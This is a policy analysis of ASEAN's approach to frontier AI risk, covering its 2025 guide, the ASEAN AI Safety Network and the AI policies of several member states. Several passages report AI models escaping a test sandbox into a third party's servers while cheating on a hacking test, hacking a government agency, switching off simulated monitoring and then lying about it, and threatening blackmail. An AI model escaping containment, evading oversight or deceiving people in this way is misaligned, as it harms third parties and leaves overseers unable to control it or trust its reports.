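The page then covers systemic effects, which arise when many people and companies use AI at once, including changes in the labour market, loss of privacy and environmental damage. None is a frontier risk in the narrow sense, yet the page explains energy use most fully, describing how computing power leads to carbon emissions and water consumption. ASEAN closes by calling for more study because researchers don't yet have rigorous methods for assessing these risks. It doesn't specify who should do this work or what findings would make ministers return to the subject.

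### Matching the risks to the recommendations

ASEAN claims in the guide's introduction that the frontier risks and the six present risks informed "several policy recommendations designed to mitigate them". The table lists each risk in section 2.2 beside the nearest recommendation so that readers can check this claim.

| Risk in section 2.2 | Nearest recommendation | Does it answer the risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
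| Help with biological and other weapons | Testing (3.5): regional benchmarks | Not directly. The benchmarks would cover safety in general, but ASEAN doesn't mention weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Security (3.6): guidelines that consider AI-written phishing and code; exchange about attackers' methods | Partly. The emphasis is on protecting organisations' own AI systems |
| Larger scams and deepfake pornography | Security (3.6), for phishing | Partly. Content provenance (3.7) does more, by helping people recognise fakes |
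| Loss of human control | Incident reporting (3.4): common terms; research (3.8) | Only indirectly. ASEAN mentions control in neither |
| Misalignment | Safety and alignment research (3.8): sharing findings | As a subject for research only |
| Jobs, privacy and energy | Research (3.8), including economic and environmental effects | Weakly. Advice on training (3.9) and data (3.2) covers jobs and privacy, but nothing would reduce energy use |

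The words "frontier risks" appear in only one of the fourteen recommendations, on secure design (section 3.6). ASEAN suggests there that future guidelines "should consider frontier risks related to security", and gives phishing and AI-written code as examples. Phishing is far less serious than an attack on a power grid, but this is the only place where ASEAN links a risk from section 2.2 to a practical task.

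The guide's testing recommendation could do much more. ASEAN wants benchmarks that reflect the region's languages, cultures and values. Its template is Project Moonshot, a free Singaporean toolkit that puts standard questions to a chatbot, scores the answers and automatically generates prompts meant to make it misbehave. These tests are well suited to finding problems such as a chatbot insulting people in Malay.

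Tests for dangerous capabilities instead measure how much a model can teach or do. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. ASEAN's interest in languages could still help with frontier risk. A filter that blocks a request about pathogens in English may let the same request through in Javanese, and testers in Southeast Asia are better placed to discover that than testers in London.

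ASEAN's definition of an incident for reporting doesn't specify whose intention counts. It covers episodes in which systems "fail to perform as intended or cause unintended harm", if the harm is severe enough. An AI agent (a system that acts by itself towards a goal) would clearly cause an incident if it broke into a hospital's network without being asked. It's less clear whether it counts as an incident when a user asks for help with a poison and the model gives it. The user intended the harm and the model did what it was told, but the developer presumably intended neither. ASEAN plans to borrow definitions from the OECD, which might settle the matter.

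### Sharing, convening and exploring

The recommendations all appear under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore". *Launch of Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes them as suggested actions that ASEAN "can consider".

Under research (3.8), ASEAN's role is to "promote or convene platforms" for sharing findings on safety and alignment. Under incident reporting (3.4), it can develop "key concepts" and a common understanding. Under security (3.6), it can use its "convening power" to encourage the exchange of good practice. A government that sends nobody to these meetings breaks no commitment, and its absence changes nothing for the companies it regulates.

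A stronger recommendation would include at least one of the things missing here. It could require developers to tell a national authority within three days when a model breaks into someone else's system, name the body that receives those reports, or set a budget for ten people to read them and test the models concerned. ASEAN couldn't impose such a duty by itself, but it could have recommended that its members do so if it hadn't decided to leave out national recommendations.

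In the guide, ASEAN suggests that "where" member states establish AI safety institutes, the institutes should talk to each other and avoid duplicating work, but it does not recommend that any member establish one. It also wants to use existing institutes to join international discussions.

The firmest proposal on testing is that ASEAN "should consider agreeing on a list of evaluation tools and techniques". The wording is tentative, but following it would produce a document, and an outsider could check whether it exists.

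Elsewhere in the guide, ASEAN uses stronger language about content provenance, writing that watermarks and similar technologies "should be accompanied by policies and enforcement measures", though it leaves the enforcement to its members. So a general dislike of enforcement can't fully explain the gentle wording on frontier risks. ASEAN was more definite about fake images, which its governments already regarded as an urgent problem.

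Soft recommendations can still be useful. If Thailand counts an attempted break-in as an AI incident and Vietnam counts only a successful one, their figures can't be combined. Any regional reporting system therefore needs shared terms first, although shared terms alone don't create one.

### The guide's claims against the evidence of 2026

In the guide's executive summary, ASEAN refers to risks from highly advanced models "which are not widespread in ASEAN at this time". This claim appears nowhere else in the guide. The word "which" could refer to either the risks or the models. The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) took it to mean the technology.

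ASEAN was right if it meant building such models. PhoGPT, the Vietnamese model in one of its case studies, has 3.7 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and its developer does not describe any ambition to compete with the leaders. Thailand's government is spending about $3 million on a Thai-language model. Bengio and colleagues say that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

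If ASEAN meant that using them was "not widespread", the claim was already doubtful in January 2025. In its advice on disclosure, ASEAN mentions the "increasing prevalence" of models from outside suppliers and their use by organisations in the region. Bengio and colleagues reproduce later Microsoft estimates that over half of Singapore's working-age population uses AI, though they think adoption across much of Asia probably remains below 10%. "Not widespread" no longer describes AI use in Singapore, although these figures cover all AI tools and don't show how many people use the most advanced ones.

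The claim that frontier risks are long-term now looks weakest for cyberattacks. In November 2025 one AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical points. In a competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Bengio and colleagues still knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but their evidence stops before December 2025.

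Infobae reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to cheat in a test of their hacking ability. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government agency in June. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* calls the June hack the first known case of a rogue AI attacking a government agency.

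Both incidents also span two categories that the guide separates, because the AI system was itself the intruder. ASEAN discusses cyberattacks as something malicious people do with AI, and controllability as a separate and more distant problem.

The risk from biological weapons remains disputed. The virology result suggests that models can supply practical knowledge that people used to acquire only in a laboratory. Developers released some models in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with extra safeguards against this risk. But Bengio and colleagues note that some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out the procedures. The question is hard to settle by experiment because a realistic test might break weapons treaties, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks. ASEAN's caution about whether AI will help someone build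 a weapon was therefore reasonable. Its "long-term" label was less reasonable, because within months developers were treating the danger as a present possibility.

The consensus on loss of control has held up better, at least as ASEAN worded it. Bengio and colleagues also concluded in February 2026 that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, which they define as a situation where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Agents at that time lost track of long tasks, and Britain's AI Security Institute had found in 2025 that models performed unevenly on the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines. In laboratories, though, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it.

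As far as is publicly known, OpenAI could still shut down its models after both break-ins in 2026, so neither amounts to loss of control in this sense. No one has shown that a system has become "fully autonomous and independent of human constraint". But the incidents show that some failures of control have already happened. A model can escape a contained environment and damage a third party's property long before it can evade everyone indefinitely. The experts' consensus may also have changed over the summer. Governments have become more worried. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 20 countries signed an open letter in September declaring that AI must remain under human control.

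Misalignment was already present in AI systems when ASEAN assigned it to "the longer term", and it did not require the self-improving agents that ASEAN imagined. Bengio and colleagues use the term for any tendency to act against people's intentions. In one of their examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, an early version of a leading chatbot threatened to blackmail a user. Whether such failures foreshadow catastrophic ones is still an open question.

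The most modest claim, that researchers lack rigorous methods for assessing these risks, has held up best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, called for better ways to assess loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again has a section on the topic.

### A first step or a postponement

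The 2025 guide shows one of the four signs of action on frontier risk, because it names the risks specifically enough. ASEAN does not make any body responsible for them, fund testing or impose any duty. The guide therefore still sets the frontier-risk agenda aside, though it goes further than the 2024 guide. ASEAN would be adapting the agenda if it built the regional benchmarks and incident terms and used them for cultural bias and scams.

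Parts of the guide suggest that naming frontier risks is a first step. ASEAN says that awareness of these risks will prepare policymakers for later advances, and that the guide will be "a foundation for ASEAN to take forward future work". The guide also mentions national safety institutes as natural partners. ASEAN's consensus rule adds some weight to this reading, because none of the ten governments blocked a text that discusses biological weapons and loss of control. If a member later argued that these subjects were outside ASEAN's remit, others could cite its agreement to the guide.

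The other reading is that the guide postpones the frontier risks, and the heading "for Future Consideration" comes close to saying so. According to the executive summary, the guide aims to give guidance on "addressing" the six present risks but "explores" the frontier ones. IMDA's page uses the same verbs. The recommendations also give priority to the present risks, since none of them mentions weapons or the control of AI systems.

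The two readings are compatible, since a government can name a problem in order to deal with it later. But the text alone better supports postponement, which explains how ASEAN arranged the whole guide. The case for a first step depends mostly on general statements about the future.

ASEAN could have changed this by promising to review section 2.2 within a year, or as soon as a developer or safety institute reported that a model had escaped a test environment and broken into someone else's computers. The second condition would have made the review due in July 2026.

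## The ASEAN AI Safety Network and the choices of other member states

ASEAN named frontier risks in its 2025 guide but made nobody responsible for them. Nine months later its leaders created the ASEAN AI Safety Network, but so far its planned work is mostly training and sharing good practice. The plans for testing AI belong to an older working group that Singapore chairs. National policies differ more than one would expect from the regional texts. For instance, Vietnam regulates AI by statute, while Singapore has no general AI statute but has a public institute that tests models.

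### The founding declaration

The Network was Malaysia's idea. The digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025, at the meeting where they launched the generative-AI guide. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a release from MyDIGITAL, the state agency that hosted the work. The leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, listed the Network among its "Priority Economic Deliverables", so it reached the leaders as an economic project.

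ASEAN (2025) opens the declaration with the members' shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI "while mitigating its associated risks". A summary by CADE, a project that supports civil-society groups in digital policy, lists the risks governments had in mind as misinformation, fraud, "cross-border harms" and uneven technical capacity among the members (*ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*).

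Misinformation and fraud are everyday misuse. Uneven capacity would make some governments cope badly with a danger from AI, but it isn't itself such a danger. Only "cross-border harms" is broad enough to include a frontier risk, such as an AI agent in one country breaking into a hospital's network in another, though it also covers ordinary crimes such as romance scams.

The Network's functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help members develop safeguards. It belongs to the member states, but ASEAN also wants foreign partners, companies, universities and civil society to take part. Everything it does is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's account mentions no power to demand access to a model or require anything of a developer.

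The leaders postponed the decision on funding. They asked the digital ministers to define an operating structure and a "sustainable funding model", and asked Malaysia to submit a formal proposal. If members contributed equally, as they do to the ASEAN Secretariat, the burden would be greatest for the poorest. Malaysia has offered to host a permanent secretariat, which could reduce that burden if it also pays for the office. Foreign partners could fund programmes, though they would probably favour those that interest them.

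### A secretariat in Kuala Lumpur and a slow first year

ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, expected the Network's initial rollout by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and announced that ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration, The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported. That endorsement added little, since the ministers' heads of government had already adopted the text. The Network still needed funding and rules for its work.

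In May 2026 Superamanian still wrote that the Network "will be established in 2026". ASEAN leaders met in Cebu that month, and in the chair's statement ASEAN (2026) covered the digital economy, cybersecurity and AI in paragraphs 71 to 80 without mentioning the Network.

The secretary-general did mention the declaration in July, at the World AI Conference in China. *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (ASEAN, 2026) calls it "a crucial step". Kao (2025) had used the same phrase eleven months earlier, in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, when officials were still drafting the declaration.

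As far as the public record shows, by late November 2026 the Network had a declaration, a host city and a capacity-building programme that Japan had agreed to support. It had published no model test, incident report or budget.

A slow first year is normal for an ASEAN body and is weak evidence of whether the Network will eventually work. In 2002, ASEAN signed an agreement on smoke from forest fires that provided for a coordinating centre, and 24 years later, in Cebu, the leaders were still looking forward to the centre's full operation. But developers release new frontier models several times a year, so a delay that is tolerable for an ordinary regional office is more harmful for the Network.

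### How the Network and the working group divide the work

The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance has a much broader mandate. According to IMDA, which chairs the group, the digital ministers expanded its role in January 2025 to lead and coordinate all "vital" AI initiatives in ASEAN. It writes regional frameworks and standards, develops assessments for particular industries, studies AI's effect on livelihoods and runs workshops. The Network is supposed to support both the group and the senior digital officials it advises.

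Some of the group's outside contacts are with companies that frontier rules would affect. The group held its fourth meeting in Singapore in June 2025, together with a Microsoft seminar on the "new AI economy". Its fifth, in September, coincided with a course for policy leaders that it organised with Google and a Singaporean school of public policy. Such contacts might help ASEAN get access to models for testing, but they also mean that officials learn about AI partly from firms with an interest in light regulation.

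The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), which the ministers adopted in Hanoi in January, is the clearest evidence of how the two bodies divide the work. The ministers agreed to deepen work with the working group on "AI testing, AI safety benchmarks and evaluation methodologies", partly through an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. They also agreed to cooperate on the Network's Partnership Programme, "which focuses on capacity building".

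So the Network trains people and the working group handles the tests. The division isn't strict, because the ministers also say elsewhere in the statement that they plan to cooperate on AI safety in general through both bodies. But it fits Gobind's description of the Network, reported by Free Malaysia Today, as a platform for "capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures".

"Safety" in the Network's name therefore refers mainly to capacity-building, most likely on everyday misuse. MyDIGITAL also lists support for "AI safety research", which could include frontier risks. The training could cover them too. For example, a week's course for officials from Laos might deal with AI-made scams and rules for buying chatbots. An extra day on how to read a developer's report on whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would cost very little, and it would help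 a government that is unlikely to have its own laboratory.

It is less clear whether the working group's tests will cover dangerous capabilities. In the Hanoi statement, the ministers named risks including disinformation, discrimination, bias and "misuse", but did not mention weapons or loss of control. They also wanted AI models that respect the region's languages and cultures. Japan's minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, recalled in The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* that many countries at the meeting had stressed this and worried about relying too much on foreign systems. He and his Cambodian counterpart agreed to cooperate on a language model for Khmer. A test programme that grows out of these concerns might well start with how well models write regional languages such as Khmer.

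The statement also includes a plan that addresses frontier risk more directly. The ministers planned to map the Hiroshima Process code of conduct to ASEAN's 2025 guide to find where the two texts correspond. The G7 group of rich democracies issued the code in 2023 as voluntary guidance for developers of the most advanced AI systems. It asks them to look for risks that include help with biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The ASEAN guide names similar dangers but recommends no tests for them. ASEAN could recommend such tests without a treaty, since the code, like the guide, is voluntary.

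### AI for small firms at the Manila summit

ASEAN's leaders met in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On the first day they adopted a declaration on AI for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* describes the declaration in some detail.

The leaders were concerned that small firms use too little AI, which they blamed on limited awareness, poor data, weak digital skills, high prices and uneven infrastructure. Their remedies include partnerships with technology companies to provide affordable tools and cloud services, training for owners, and an awareness campaign in local languages. They also want to reach women-led businesses and firms in remote areas.

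On governance, they encouraged members to strengthen voluntary frameworks, in line with their national laws, to promote transparency, accountability, cybersecurity, sensible handling of data and human oversight. Members can also explore "voluntary and flexible" ways to measure how ready small firms are for AI. The digital ministers will coordinate the work with help from the working group, and the Philippines will report on progress. Asianet Newsable doesn't mention the Network among the bodies given tasks.

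A bakery in Cebu might start using an AI agent for orders and invoices. Under the declaration's advice, the owner would protect customers' data, check the agent's decisions and remain responsible for them. This is good advice about the bakery's own use of AI, but a criminal could use a frontier model to break into its payment system whether or not it has adopted AI. The owner can install updates but can't find out how good the newest models are at hacking, so someone with testers and access to the models has to do that.

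### What DEFA binds members to do

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a treaty that ASEAN members signed in November, has more legal weight than any of ASEAN's AI guides. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines presented it as a way for ASEAN to help shape AI. "We do not accept that ASEAN should just be customers to the AI revolution," he said, according to the Daily Tribune's *Marcos cites DEFA, power grid as chairship milestones* (2026).

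Most of DEFA concerns trade, however. In Cebu, ASEAN said the agreement's subjects include e-commerce, electronic payments and invoices, digital identity, cybersecurity, data flows, competition and talent. AI came near the end of the list, under "cooperation on emerging technologies". Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described the agreement's two main priorities as smooth cross-border payments and common customs declarations, according to *رئيس وزراء ماليزيا*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet El Balad.

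Some promises in a binding treaty demand more than others. If a member must accept another's electronic invoices, traders will notice whether it does, but a member can meet a promise to cooperate on AI by sending an official to a meeting. In an earlier digital-trade treaty, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand promised only to try to promote frameworks for AI governance.

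DEFA gives ASEAN a binding text that covers AI, but it does not require members to test frontier models or report their failures. Its cybersecurity provisions may matter more for frontier risk than its AI provisions, because countries can share information about intrusions whether a person or an AI system carried them out.

ASEAN was already building a regional computer emergency response team for that purpose outside DEFA. The team, launched in Singapore in October 2024, is meant to exchange information about cyberattacks among the members. In Cebu the leaders welcomed progress in making it operational. If an AI agent attacked a Philippine hospital, this team would be a more natural recipient of the warning than the AI Safety Network. However, the team has no frontier-AI mandate. A simple first step would be to add a line to its reports recording whether an AI system planned or carried out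 the attack.

### The Japan–ASEAN partnership

On 17 November Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced in Manila the launch of a Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. It is meant to deal with emerging risks from the rapid development of AI, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026).

The phrase "Safety and Security" makes this the summit result most likely to concern frontier models. Japan could contribute expertise, since it opened an AI safety institute in 2024. But neither news report gives a budget, a responsible agency or an example of the risks. Anews' *ASEAN, Japan hold 29th summit in Manila, pledge stronger cooperation* (2026) reports Takaichi's concern about vulnerabilities from advances in AI in the same sentence as her plans for critical minerals and supply chains, and lists AI cooperation beside digital connectivity.

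The partnership doesn't yet name a frontier risk, so it doesn't meet even the first of the four signs of action. It could quickly meet several if the two sides agreed, for example, that Japanese and Southeast Asian testers would test new models in six regional languages for hacking ability. If they mainly extend the cooperation they planned in Hanoi, the money will go to courses, benchmarks and local models.

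India and ASEAN committed to using AI responsibly in disaster management, including early warning and relief coordination, IANS reported in *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said China had agreed to transfer AI technology and train people from Malaysia and other ASEAN countries, according to El Balad. Malaysia also wanted to work with China on governance frameworks and safeguards, The Star reported in *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

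These offers are attractive to a government with few AI specialists. They also make it easy to spend all year on AI cooperation without asking what the most capable models can do.

### Singapore

All four governments discussed below have agreed to at least one text that names frontier risks, because every ASEAN member at the time accepted the 2025 guide. If that guide counted, all four would automatically show the first sign, so this section separates joint texts from each government's own work.

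Singapore comes closest to taking up the frontier-risk agenda. In May 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million in public funds, so the institute began with researchers and funding. It studies how to test models, build safer ones and check where content comes from. It also works with its counterparts in Britain, Japan and elsewhere. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain's led the cybersecurity tests.

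Fraud and data leaks are mostly everyday risks, so the exercise is only moderate evidence of work on frontier risk. The Singapore Consensus is more relevant because it covers loss of control and the government convened the scientists who wrote it. It lists research priorities for the whole field, including assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release, but it doesn't commit Singapore to funding any of them.

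Singapore has also issued guidance on AI agents. In January 2026 IMDA published a governance framework that advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, require human approval at important steps, test the agent and monitor it in use. These measures would reduce the damage if an agent went wrong. The framework is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that use agents. An escape during a developer's own tests, like the one in July 2026, happens before most of this advice applies.

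Singapore doesn't seem to plan to push for frontier testing when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) describes plans for shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore would build on Philippine efforts to get small firms to use AI. The article dates from June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the plans may have changed.

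Singapore narrowly counts as taking up the agenda. It has named frontier risks, has an institute responsible for them and funds testing capacity, but it imposes no duty on frontier developers. Testing is the weakest part of the case. A stricter judge could require published tests of dangerous capabilities led by Singapore's own institute, and classify Singapore as adapting the agenda until such tests are published.

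### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI statute, the Law on Artificial Intelligence, in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Suppliers classify their own systems and must show that any high-risk ones meet the required standards. Companies also have duties when a serious incident occurs, including notifying the authorities. Systems in use before March 2026 have at least a year to comply.

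This is far more than Singapore requires by law. But the risk levels depend mainly on where a system is used and whom it could harm, and a product that looks harmless can have dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the company from the discussion of the 2024 guide, whose general-purpose office assistant can also find and exploit software flaws, were based in Hanoi. It could reasonably classify an assistant for letters and spreadsheets as medium or low risk. If the assistant then broke into another firm's network, the incident rules would apply. Vietnam would discover the danger after the harm was done, though a test before release might have revealed it earlier.

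Vietnam could narrow this gap without a new statute, because the law leaves it to the government to specify which systems are high-risk. The government could list general-purpose models that score above a set level on hacking or virology tests as high-risk. Vietnam would then need an institute like Singapore's to run those tests or check a foreign developer's results.

For now Vietnam is adapting the frontier-risk agenda by applying one of its characteristic tools, incident reporting, to AI harms in general. This duty to report incidents is the closest any of the four governments comes to a binding rule on frontier risk, since its wording is broad enough to cover a severe cyberattack by an AI system. But the duty isn't aimed at frontier models, and Vietnam has no known programme to test them.

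### Malaysia

Malaysia set up a National AI Office under its Ministry of Digital in 2024. According to Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act*, the office has to promote innovation, develop governance frameworks and bring government, industry and researchers together. The country's development plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to make Malaysia one of the world's leading AI nations by 2030. Having one office both promote AI and prepare rules for it is common in the region, but it gives officials some reason to avoid anything that might deter investors.

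The ministry has also been preparing an AI governance bill. Other governments can learn from it what Malaysia intends, but developers don't have to comply with it until parliament passes it. Malaysia therefore has no binding AI law to compare with Vietnam's, and the bill doesn't count as a duty on the scale.

Malaysia's main contribution is the Network. A regional safety body is a tool of the frontier-risk agenda, and Malaysia has directed this one towards training, common safeguards and misuse. Malaysia is therefore an example of adapting the agenda, although a weak one while the Network has produced so little. Malaysia could change this more easily than any other member because, as the lead country, it still has influence over the Network's working plan. It could propose a small programme in which members that have testers share their results on dangerous capabilities with members that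 have no testers.

### The Philippines as chair

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said the Philippines would propose a regional legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. Its programme as chair focused on AI adoption instead. In Cebu, ASEAN leaders welcomed 19 Philippine economic priorities, which presented AI as a "transformative tool" for small firms and health services.

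The Philippines also proposed an AI hub to give small firms tools, training, advice and shared computing power. ASEAN scheduled an AI summit in the Philippines for September to collect ideas from companies and build partnerships for AI adoption. Together with the Manila declaration and DEFA, these proposals form a coherent programme for small businesses, but none of them would enable a government to determine whether a new model can help someone attack a water system.

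The computing power could eventually be useful for testing. In Cebu the leaders welcomed ASEAN's first shared high-performance computer, which all members can use and which runs at 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. California's frontier-AI law of 2025 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. At its rated speed, ASEAN's machine would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

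or about 750 years, to do that many. Ratings depend on the precision of the arithmetic, so the real time could be ten or more times shorter, but nobody is going to train a frontier model on it. Testing needs far less. The machine could put thousands of questions to a modest model that anyone can download, provided that officials reserved time for it and hired people who knew what to ask. ASEAN intends it for research in AI, data analysis and scientific simulation.

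The Philippines has named frontier risks in joint texts, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026), it has also endorsed the declaration of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as has Singapore. The declaration focuses on access to AI, trusted adoption and innovation. The Philippines has no known frontier testing programme and imposes no duty on frontier developers, so it counts as setting the frontier-risk agenda aside.

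### Binding law and frontier risk compared

Vietnam would rank first by strictness of AI law, with Malaysia somewhere behind it because of its bill. Singapore ranks first on frontier risk, although it has no general AI statute. The table shows strictness of law and frontier risk in separate columns.

| | Singapore | Vietnam | Malaysia | Philippines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding general AI law | No | Yes, since March 2026 | No, a bill | No |
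| Names a frontier risk | Yes, in joint texts and the research agenda it convened | In joint texts | In joint texts | In joint texts |
| Makes a body responsible for it | Yes, the AI Safety Institute | None known | None known; the National AI Office covers AI generally | None known |
| Funds testing capacity | Yes, though its best-known tests concern fraud and data leaks | None known | None known | None known |
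| Imposes a duty concerning it | No | Not specifically; the incident duty could cover some cases | No | No |
| Result | Taking up, narrowly | Adapting | Adapting, through the Network | Setting aside |

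## Indonesia's domestic AI policy

Indonesia is missing from the table above because its main AI rules are still drafts. The government has published a national strategy, an ethics circular and a white paper, none of which binds companies. It has also drafted two presidential regulations, which President Prabowo Subianto hasn't signed. Descriptions by lawyers and reporters suggest that these deal mainly with welfare programmes, personal data, discrimination and deepfakes. In November 2026, officials began preparing rules against attacks by AI agents.

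### From the 2020 strategy to two drafts

Indonesia's technology agency published the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045 in August 2020. The strategy prioritized health, public administration, education and research, food security, and transport and cities. The government planned to put it into a presidential regulation that would oblige everyone involved to meet its targets, but had made no significant progress by August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Indonesian law firm ABNR. Ministries are therefore not legally required to follow the strategy.

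In December 2023 the communications ministry issued Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on AI ethics. Its nine principles include inclusivity, transparency, personal data protection and respect for intellectual property, and they overlap heavily with the seven in the ASEAN guide. A circular is not a type of legislation in Indonesia. The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, called it "soft regulation" that might become a basis for higher rules, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP* (2024). The minister at the time, Budi Arie Setiadi, went further in InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI*, describing the circular as a bridge to a comprehensive AI statute, which parliament would have to pass.

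The ministry has since become the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, or Komdigi. According to the digital-rights group EngageMedia (2025), it formed a national task force in 2025 with seven working groups, on subjects such as ethics, infrastructure and talent, to draw up an AI roadmap. The ministry then published a white paper with priorities for 2025 to 2029, which the OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes as a way to carry out the 2020 strategy. Universitas Gadjah Mada points out that the white paper makes the state budget the main source of money for innovation. But a white paper doesn't commit parliament to funding its plans.

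One AI-specific rule does bind companies. Ministerial Regulation No. 15 of 2025, in effect since 22 October 2025, requires businesses that do "AI-based programming" to adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The regulation covers only companies under one business classification code, which the government has since changed without amending the regulation. It probably doesn't cover foreign developers that sell access to their models from abroad.

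The two draft presidential regulations would outrank all these texts. One contains the AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and the other concerns AI ethics. In VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*, Nezar said the main reason for choosing this form is that a presidential regulation can apply in all institutions. One ministry's circular has little authority over another ministry. Irma Handayani, who leads Komdigi's team on AI regulation, told Okezone (2026) that the drafts should encourage innovation and guide the use and development of AI.

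A presidential regulation ranks below a statute. Under Indonesia's 2011 law on lawmaking, only statutes and regional regulations can create crimes, so neither draft presidential regulation could impose prison sentences.

### The missed target dates

Komdigi has announced at least four dates for the roadmap or its regulation:

- July 2025. Komdigi planned to launch the roadmap that month, but the public consultation on the white paper was still running in August.
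- September 2025. On 29 August, the last day of the extended consultation, Nezar said that the draft regulation would be ready the next month, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025).
- Early 2026. In October 2025 the minister, Meutya Hafid, said that the draft had been complete since August, that the State Secretariat had it and that the Law Ministry was checking it against other rules. She expected the president to issue it early the next year, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025).
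- Some time in 2026. In June Meutya said that her ministry had consulted several American companies, changed the draft and submitted the updated version to the State Secretariat, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). The Jakarta Post later gave the target as the end of the year.

The president can issue such a regulation without a parliamentary vote, so parliament can't be the cause of this delay. The draft went to the State Secretariat at least twice, which suggests that the government reopened a text it had called finished.

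Accounts of the ethics draft are also unclear. MLex, a regulatory news service, described it as both "90 percent complete" and awaiting the president's signature, which seem inconsistent. On 2 December 2026, Nezar proposed four steps to help the press survive AI, the third of which was drafting the ethics regulation, according to Okezone's *Wamenkomdigi Usulkan 4 Langkah Strategis Jaga Keberlanjutan Media di Era AI* (2026). As far as the public record shows, Prabowo had signed neither regulation by then.

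### What the roadmap draft would do

Indonesia's draft AI roadmap sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI from 2026 to 2029, especially in the president's priority programmes. The president had not yet signed the draft when Reuters saw it, according to the Reuters report carried by The Telegraph India.

The largest of these is a $15 billion plan for free meals. Officials would use AI to design menus for each region, monitor kitchen hygiene, predict how much food is needed and detect irregularities. They would also combine the programme's records with health data to get early warning of emergencies. AI would help analyse results and tuberculosis tests in a separate programme of free health checks.

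The meals programme would benefit from better monitoring. Tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025, and the government later fired the programme's head, whom the authorities arrested. Inspectors who measure temperatures themselves would monitor kitchens better than a model that looks for irregularities in the records kitchens submit, because the model may miss a problem if a kitchen invents its readings.

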